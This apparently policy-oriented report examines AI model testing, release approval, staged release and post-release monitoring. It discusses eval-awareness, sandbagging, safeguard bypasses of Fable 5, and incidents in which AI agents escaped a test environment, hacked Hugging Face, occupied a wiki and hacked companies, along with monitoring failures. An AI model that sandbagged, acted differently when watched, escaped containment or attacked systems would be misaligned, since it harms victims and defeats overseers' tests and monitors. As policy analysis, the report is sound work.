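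Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025, models misbehaved more when researchers removed their awareness of the test, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking, so a single overall rate can mislead.

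A high rate of test awareness therefore weakens the evidence that a model is hiding nothing, though it doesn't prove concealment. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials, recognises 80% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 2,000 trials provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 30,000 failures a day to 150,000. If the model recognised every trial, even 300 million clean ones would not limit its failure rate in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

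A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for claims about how it will behave of its own accord. A claim that criminals couldn't use an open-weight model to do harm depends mainly on the model's abilities, so awareness undermines that claim only if the model deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests already give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and sandbagging would make that bound even looser.

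Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations. They can also alter a model's internal signals to suppress its awareness of being tested, as Hua and colleagues did in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Outside testers need the model's weights to do this and rarely have them before release.

### Why weak tests are still useful

Defenders of testing can accept these limits and still point out that large hazards are easy to find. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond it 48% of the time. At that rate, the chance that ten independent runs would all miss the problem is about 1 in 700.

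GPT-6 Astra did it in 0% of cases, which is strong evidence of improvement. But if the test had 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, even in identical conditions. A later update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Tests can also show developers that they have been too confident, even when the tests don't measure a risk precisely. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests led to real incidents.

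A single success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a single failure can't rule the ability out, because someone may succeed with a better method. According to Forkast, UK AISI found that in simulated environments, GPT-6 Astra could plant malicious code in other people's software. More testing can't reverse that finding, although it may show that the attack would be harder against a defended target.

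Testers come closest to showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability when its score levels off well below the dangerous level even as they keep giving it more resources. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual resource cap. UK AISI is trying to define the smallest budget at which a result becomes informative, by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score can also level off because of how testers set up the task, so different tools might raise it further.

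## When should a release need permission?

Testing leaves some doubt about almost every model, so an authority that can block releases has to decide how much doubt justifies making a developer wait. People go without a useful model in the meantime, but the delay is worthwhile if it brings information that could change the decision and that the developer couldn't act on after releasing the model.

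### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out this reasoning for land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. The owner of a forest can preserve it now and cut it down later, but can't undo the cutting. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of development must exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for the lost chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both results hold even if the owner doesn't mind risk. Waiting is valuable only because the owner expects to learn something before deciding.

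Suppose people could use an AI model for two years. The model brings benefits worth 10 in each year of use. There is an 8% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 100 in each year of use. One year of use reveals whether it is dangerous. The expected value of the first year is 10 − 0.08 × 100, or 2.

If the developer can withdraw the model, it keeps a safe model in service for the second period and withdraws a dangerous one. The second period is then worth 0.92 × 10, or 9.2, which brings the total for both periods to 11.2. If the developer can't withdraw the model, what it learns makes no difference, so the second period is worth 2, like the first, and the total is 4.

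The developer could instead spend the first period testing and lose that period's benefits. With a perfect test, the developer would then release the model only if it was safe, and this plan is worth 9.2.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with withdrawal possible | 2 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Release now, with withdrawal impossible | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
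| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous models | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Wait for a test that catches none | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, the developer should release a hosted model immediately but test an open-weight model first, even if the two are otherwise identical.

No real test is perfect. If a test catches a share d of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.08 × (1 − d) and causes a net loss of 90. Waiting is then worth 9.2 − 7.2 × (1 − d), or 2 + 7.2d. This exceeds 4, the value of publishing the weights immediately, if d is more than about 0.28, so waiting would be worthwhile even for a test that missed seven in ten dangerous models.

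False alarms raise the standard a test must meet. If the test also fails a share f of safe models, waiting loses a further 9.2f. A test that catches half of dangerous models therefore justifies waiting only if it fails fewer than about 17% of safe ones.

The answer also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the chance is below about 5%, publishing at once is better than waiting even for a perfect test, because a whole period of benefits is too much to give up. Above 10%, the model does more expected harm than good, so the developer shouldn't publish it without a test.

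Waiting is more worthwhile when the model will be used for longer. Over ten periods, publishing at once is worth 20, while waiting one period is worth 9 × (2 + 7.2d), so waiting is better if the test catches more than about 3% of dangerous models. However, if most of the benefits come early, before a better model replaces this one, a delay loses more value than this calculation suggests.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of danger for a real model that precisely. The arithmetic is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who both accept it can reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the chance of danger is 1% and the other thinks it is 8%.

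### Does testing or use reveal the danger?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that every industry could adopt. They assume that the technology might have disastrous uses, that the damage would be greater if the technology were more powerful, and that some industries couldn't switch back after adopting it. They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Industries should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting where it could do the least damage.

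In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. Under their learning rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

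In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay takes away only a small part of a very large future benefit. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces. They stress how uncertain the inputs are, so the decades illustrate the argument and aren't a forecast.

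Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that delay allows people to learn about harms. If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by delaying it. Gans calls learning through use "learning by doing", as opposed to "lab learning", and assumes that wider use makes people more likely to discover a hidden danger.

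When adoption can be reversed, learning by doing is a reason to release sooner. It can even justify a release that does more expected harm than good at first. With the benefits and harms in the example, this holds as long as the chance of danger is below about 18%.

When adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial should hold some of it back in case early use reveals a problem. If the planner expects it to be harmful, they should still run a small trial, unless even good results wouldn't justify wider use.

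Suppose the developer in the example could release the model at a fraction x of full scale. This partial release could never be reversed, and it would have a chance x of revealing any danger. The total expected value over both periods is 2 + 9.2x − 7.2x², which peaks at about 4.9 when x is about 0.64, compared with 4 for a full release and 2 for none. A partial release does better because it can reveal a danger while the developer can still withhold the rest.

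Each account of learning fits some AI dangers better than others. Before a model is released, testers can alter it and give it hard problems to find out whether it helps people make weapons, but they can't learn in a laboratory how millions of people will come to depend on it. Gans makes a similar point about education, where AI may first make students' work harder to assess and only later provide new ways of learning.

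Open weights weaken the case for learning by doing. The developer of a hosted model can observe how people use it, but Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can no longer do this once it publishes the weights. It may then learn of a danger only when someone reports the harm.

### Why a developer might not wait

A developer that needs no one's permission may release a model too early, because it usually collects much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. Suppose the developer in the example receives all the benefits and bears a fifth of the harm. Each period of use is worth 10 − 0.08 × 20, or 8.4, to the developer, so immediate release is worth 16.8, while waiting for a perfect test is worth only 9.2. The developer would publish the weights at once, although society would be better off if it waited.

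Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion about companies in general and consider remedies short of approval. A government could tax each use of the technology by the expected harm that the company doesn't bear. It could also bar the technology from the most sensitive industries until a set date while allowing it in others. Both remedies suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at home makes no payment that a government could tax, and an authority can't easily keep published weights out of a particular industry. An authority may be able to act on every copy of an open-weight model only before the weights are published.

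### Where drug-style approval fits poorly

Even if society would gain from a delay, an approval system might not deliver it. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to follow the testing rules, since they can't sell the product otherwise, and the test results let the regulator use the veto sensibly. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, not from the regulator's decision.

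Carpenter and Ezell identify conditions that make this work for medicines and compare them with the AI industry.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear object to approve | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into larger systems, so it is hard to say when it becomes a new one |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor that submits the dossier | A few large developers, plus many businesses that alter or deploy their models |
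| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with statistics for each | Harms that nobody has yet seen or can assign a probability to |
| Visible testing and development | Trials that involve hospitals, funders and the regulator | Development and testing that companies can largely keep private |
| Control over unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies | Few such institutions, and laboratories that can operate abroad |

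Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these problems the most serious. One is enforcing the rules on testing and release. The other is that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Testers tend to study dangers they can already imagine. They compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

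Oversight also requires staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds or thousands of figures to regulators every quarter. AI developers have no comparable reporting routine.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval. They suggest starting with registration, reporting and incident collection, from which regulators would learn what to measure. Governments could detect large training runs by the computing power they need, and high costs may keep the number of leading developers small enough to supervise. Strict rules in one country wouldn't necessarily drive others to compete by offering weaker ones. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation, but it moved towards the American standard.

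Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may fail if the worst harm comes early, because society may not recover well enough to apply the lesson. Reporting rules might reveal that a hosted model is dangerous in time to withdraw it, but open weights can't be recalled once released, so the same discovery would help only with the next release.

### A system with two gates

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval system for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Requiring approval before training covers the risk that someone steals the weights of a model the developer never meant to publish, which a release rule can't cover.

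The proposal identifies five main difficulties:

- stopping developers from deploying models without approval
- specifying what makes a model ready for deployment
- running experiments that give reliable answers
- identifying safe models early, so they can skip the process
- keeping the administrative burden low

A good early filter would make the system cheaper to run. Regulators could quickly identify models that add nothing to what people can already download, and focus on the few that might be the first to offer a dangerous ability. A poor filter would either delay hundreds of harmless models or let a dangerous one through.

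An approval system would also need to treat hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate deployments. Otherwise a developer could get approval to host a model with filters and account checks, then publish the weights under the same decision.

### How the US restricted three models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted three leading models, although President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing.

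Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

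The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this added no risk. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

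Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government didn't explain its concern in detail in the order, so outsiders have heard mainly Anthropic's side. Anthropic did say the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026) but kept the limits on Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

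By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

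The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was complying to reach a broad release sooner, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests, and on 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Mitchell reported that a source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

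The dispute continued after the launch. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was now deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes. The White House still called participation voluntary.

All three models were hosted, and Anthropic shut off its two within hours of the order. The example therefore favours releasing first and correcting later when a model can be shut off. A permission requirement would be more valuable for open-weight models, because no order to an American company could remove downloaded copies, but the government's review framework exempts them. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which publishes model weights.

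### Delay, favouritism and speech

Critics of requiring approval often cite medicines that reached patients too late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after a White House adviser suggested that AI models should be "proven safe" like drugs, gives the example of beta blockers. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for approving harmful products but not for holding back useful ones. A model may be obsolete within 10 to 15 months, so even a short review could take up much of its useful life.

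Supporters of approval can answer that reviewing an AI model needn't take as long as developing a drug. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public launch in 13 days. Supporters can also propose delaying only the publication of the weights, so that most people can use a hosted version in the meantime. That helps less for users who need the weights themselves, such as some hospitals and security teams. An authority should count their losses when it decides how long to spend on a review.

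The essay also argues that requiring approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays that would ruin a start-up or a university laboratory. *Certified Safe* would reduce this problem by covering only the largest projects. But a well-funded newcomer whose whole business is publishing weights could still exceed a threshold based on project size, and unlike an established company, it could not earn money from hosted models while it waited for approval.

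Political favouritism is harder to guard against. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, expects any agency that can block models to punish companies the government dislikes, especially because AI models produce political and artistic expression. It also thinks the improvised system of 2026 is in some ways worse than formal approval. The public had no standard for judging Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic had to negotiate its return in private, and companies had no clear way to challenge the government's decisions.

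The Cato Institute therefore wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and has clear limits and oversight. Supporters of requiring approval could accept nearly all of this, including published reasons and a right of appeal. Their best argument is that a government with broad export powers will intervene in a crisis anyway, so it is safer to settle the rules beforehand. The Cato Institute's best reply is that the FDA has such rules and, in the institute's view, can still impose extra reviews for political reasons.

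The essay's last objection is that requiring approval for AI models would amount to requiring permission before someone speaks or publishes, which the First Amendment makes very difficult for the US government to do. Encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon for export purposes, provides a partial precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling later that year, so it isn't binding.

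Defenders of approval could reply that weights do more than express ideas, because a computer can run them to attack a network. A law would stand a better chance if it depended on such measured abilities and ignored the opinions in a model's output. Critics can answer that encryption code also did things when a computer ran it, and that researchers publish weights partly to share knowledge. The objection is strongest for open weights, because releasing them is publishing them.

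### Staged release as a middle course

Staged release provides some of the information from real use that Gans wants, before the developer does anything irreversible. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners, then through wider hosted access, and finally as public weights.

Security partners can look for dangerous abilities while few people have access. Hosted use then shows how people try to get around the safeguards and how popular the model is likely to be. Z.AI could still have stopped after either of these steps.

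In the two-period example, suppose the developer hosts the model for the first period and publishes the weights in the second unless it has found a danger. If hosted use reveals a share h of dangerous models, the total value is 4 + 7.2h. This is never less than the 4 from publishing immediately, and it reaches 11.2 if hosted use reveals every dangerous model.

The calculation assumes that hosting provides the same net value as publication. If it provides only half as much, because some people can't use a hosted model, the first period is worth 1 instead of 2. Hosted use then has to reveal at least 14% of dangerous models to justify the delay. That threshold is low, but hosted use might not reach it for dangers that appear only after someone retrains the model, so a developer also needs to test altered versions during the hosted stage.

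Tse and colleagues also suggest giving vetted researchers access or letting approved users download the weights. Approved downloads are much riskier than hosting, because a single recipient can pass the files on. Meta released LLaMA this way, and it leaked within about a week.

A developer can also widen what a model will do, instead of who may use it, but only while the model stays hosted. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked a very broad range of biology questions, and Anthropic later rewrote the filter to let more harmless questions through. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

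A developer that stages a release voluntarily also decides when to take the next step, and a rival's launch may tempt it to hurry. The law could combine staging with approval by letting developers open hosted access after notifying an authority, but requiring permission before they publish the weights of a highly capable model. The authority would need a deadline, and the law would need a rule for missed deadlines. A short-staffed authority could let through an irreversible release if silence counted as approval, or block a safe model without giving a reason if silence counted as refusal. Allowing a court to order the authority to decide, but not to approve publication itself, would avoid both outcomes, though the decision would take longer.

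## What can monitoring after release still correct?

Some flaws appear only once people use a model, as with medicines, even if an authority approved the release. Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence of harm after release and acting on it. It can correct a great deal while the developer controls the model people use, but much less once users run their own copies.

### From noticing a harm to reaching every user

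To correct a flaw, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a particular model, decide what to do, fix or withdraw the model, and get the correction to everyone affected. If any of these steps fails, the earlier ones achieve little.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer can search its own records of use | The developer depends on reports from users, victims and researchers |
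| Trace | Account records can show which model and customer were involved | An output may not reveal which model produced it, or who had altered the model |
| Decide | The developer can restrict the model while it investigates | The developer can pause only its own downloads while it investigates |
| Fix or withdraw | The developer changes the model or its filters, or switches it off | The developer publishes corrected weights or deletes its pages |
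| Reach everyone | All users get the change | Only people who install the new version get the change |

Suppose a developer finds a flaw 30 days after release, when 10,000 users are running the model. One fix reaches all of them if the model is hosted, but if it is open-weight and 70% of users install the fix, 3,000 stay exposed. These figures and the ones below are illustrative. Those below count the total days of exposure in the first year, assuming that all users started running the model on the day of release and that those who install the fix do so immediately.

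| Model | Flaw found after | Share that gets the fix | Deployment-days exposed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 30 days | 100% | 300,000 |
| Hosted | 10 days | 100% | 100,000 |
| Open-weight | 30 days | 70% | 1,305,000 |
| Open-weight | 10 days | 70% | 1,165,000 |
| Open-weight | 30 days | 90% | 635,000 |

Finding the flaw 20 days sooner cuts exposure by two-thirds for the hosted model but by only 11% for the open-weight one. For the open-weight model, persuading users to update helps far more, since raising the share who do from 70% to 90% roughly halves exposure.

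Derivatives make it harder to correct a model after release. If all 10,000 deployments run modified versions, the makers of those versions have to adopt the fix before their users can. With 70% adoption at each stage, the fix reaches 49% of deployments and leaves 5,100 exposed. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open-weight model can cause failures in many products at once, because many developers build on the same few models.

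Updates correct accidents much better than deliberate misuse. A hospital whose model gives wrong doses wants the correction, but a criminal who chose a model because it helps with fraud will keep the old version. Announcing a flaw may also tell attackers what to look for in copies that haven't been updated.

### How soon must developers report an incident?

Reporting laws are meant to involve authorities early. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI system breaks out of its test environment, so US reporting duties come mainly from state law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and its voluntary Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*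 gives two of them.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (both from the start of 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

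The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. New York and Illinois use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as California, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an incident is serious under the AI Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss that reveals a dangerous flaw may not meet this definition.

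Companies have been slow to report incidents when they could choose their own timing. After one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the Australian health service's statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

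The European Commission tries to make reporting less risky for companies by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission also expects developers to record relevant information continuously, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. The developer of a hosted model can keep such records, but when someone else runs a downloaded copy, any records are on that person's computer.

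### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that they gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that no customer data was stolen.

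Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so sophisticated. The public did not learn which laboratory until five days after the disclosure, when OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

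*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 31 July) quotes an official who said that both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. No authority found the attack independently. Police learned of it from the victim, and the Commission learned of it from OpenAI, the company responsible.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters draws on a talk by two OpenAI employees and reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch its models' behaviour, which was discovered about two months late through an unrelated outage. After OpenAI closed the weaknesses the models had used, a model that was still running returned to the same behaviour within two days. A developer therefore has to check that a fix has worked, even when it controls every copy of the model.

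OpenAI was at least able to halt development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks while it investigated, and it tightened its monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the duty, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible had not been released. Fischer and Presta add that the attack arguably caused none of the listed outcomes. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

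There are good arguments that the incident had to be reported. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. MLex (2026) notes that the research exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, though it's unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

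The case for a duty to report incidents is much weaker if they involve only unreleased models, but developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to set up a channel for reporting incidents in testing.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which is based on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies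 had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Two other cases show how much monitoring depends on outsiders. OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts before independent researchers discovered them. In September, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

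Accounts of the wiki case conflict. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed one. The Commission would not tell Reuters when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

### What an EU withdrawal order can do

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating enforcement powers, starting with a demand for documents. After evaluating a model, the office can require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

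The office may struggle to use these powers often. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible had 36 people. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers declare.

A withdrawal order can work almost completely for a hosted model, because the company that receives it also runs the servers. For an open-weight model, the order reaches the developer but not the people who have copies. Someone who got the files from a third party has no contract with the developer requiring them to give the files up, and some holders live outside the EU.

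A car recall works because the owner wants the repair and the manufacturer usually has a register of buyers. Returning a copy of a model's weights, however, would achieve nothing unless the holder also destroyed every other copy, which nobody could check.

A regulator's order can still slow the spread of an open-weight model. Large hosting sites might remove their copies, and businesses might stop using a model that the regulator had called dangerous. This would help most when the model has flaws that harm ordinary users, and least when criminals want the model.

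### Watching models that the developer can't see

Developers of open-weight models need substitutes for direct observation. Tse and colleagues discuss several but say that these substitutes don't close the gap in visibility.

A developer can track derivatives of its model on public sites such as Hugging Face and test the popular ones. People who publish derivatives don't always declare which model they started from, so researchers have developed ways to infer a model's parent from its weights, and have proposed a searchable map of public models. A developer could learn from this tracking that thousands of people are downloading a version with its safeguards removed, but not what they do with it. Tracking also misses versions that people share privately.

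Fingerprints in the weights can help an investigator trace a derivative model they have obtained, and watermarks can help if they have only a model's output. Tse and colleagues judge that people can defeat the methods for tracing weights with some effort, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder. Tse and colleagues don't give error rates. A developer that relies on such a method should measure how often the mark survives fine-tuning, merging and quantisation, and how often the method wrongly identifies an unrelated model as a derivative.

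Even a low rate of false matches produces many wrong flags when there are millions of models to search. Suppose a fingerprint finds 90% of a model's 3,000 derivatives on Hugging Face but also flags 1% of unrelated models. Among the site's roughly 2.67 million repositories, it would flag 2,700 correctly and about 26,700 wrongly, so only one flag in 11 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. According to Küsters, OpenAI had a similar difficulty in the Hugging Face case. Staff could recognise suspicious reasoning in a single record afterwards, but an alarm based on such signs would have gone off far too often across millions of records.

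Hosting sites can act on what they find more easily than developers can. They can remove a dangerous version, check the identity of people who want a sensitive model, and watch for unusual use if they also run models for customers. A site that requires an account for downloads could warn everyone who took a flawed version. These measures depend on sites being willing to take them, and identity checks would deter some legitimate users who value privacy.

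Sharing warnings about misuse can help even if nobody finds or deletes the copies of a released model. If a company sees criminals using its hosted model for a new kind of fraud, it can warn banks and other developers that people may be doing the same with open-weight models, so they can change their own systems. After the break-in, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Full details can also help other attackers, so companies may need to warn affected organisations privately before publishing them.

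None of these substitutes has a record that justifies much confidence, and the record of direct observation is mixed. OpenAI itself ran the agents behind the wiki posts, yet it missed the posts for two months.

### What the monitoring plan should promise

A developer can make its monitoring plan checkable by committing to specific actions and deadlines. The table shows what the developer of Larch, the invented open-weight model, might promise, again with illustrative numbers.

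| Step | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Notice | Answer outside reports within two working days, and retest Larch and its ten most downloaded derivatives every month at first |
| Trace | Give hosting sites a fingerprint, with measured error rates for fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies |
| Decide | Name the person who decides, and act within three days if any altered version scores above 37% on the biology test |
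| Fix or withdraw | Publish a correction or remove the official pages, and test whether the correction works |
| Reach everyone | Tell hosting sites, known users and likely targets, and publish the share of known deployments that have updated after 30 and 90 days |

The retesting schedule is adapted from one that Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose for some medical AI devices in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, in which the intervals between tests lengthen as long as the results stay stable. Larch's weights won't change by themselves, but other people's methods for altering them will improve, so its developer should also retest whenever a much better method appears. The plan should continue after the developer withdraws the model.

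Coleman and Pencina also want hospitals that use the same device to pool their results in a shared registry, which would send alerts to the manufacturer, the hospitals and the FDA. Businesses that run the same open-weight model could do something similar without showing the developer their customers' data. A registry would be good at finding errors but poor at finding crime, because it would miss anyone who didn't want to take part.

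Small developers may be unable to afford monitoring, and even the FDA has said that it lacks the resources to greatly expand its monitoring of devices. Coleman and Pencina would therefore concentrate monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of seriously harming patients. A similar limit for AI would exempt most open-weight models, which few people download and can't do much damage.

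### Harms that monitoring can only record

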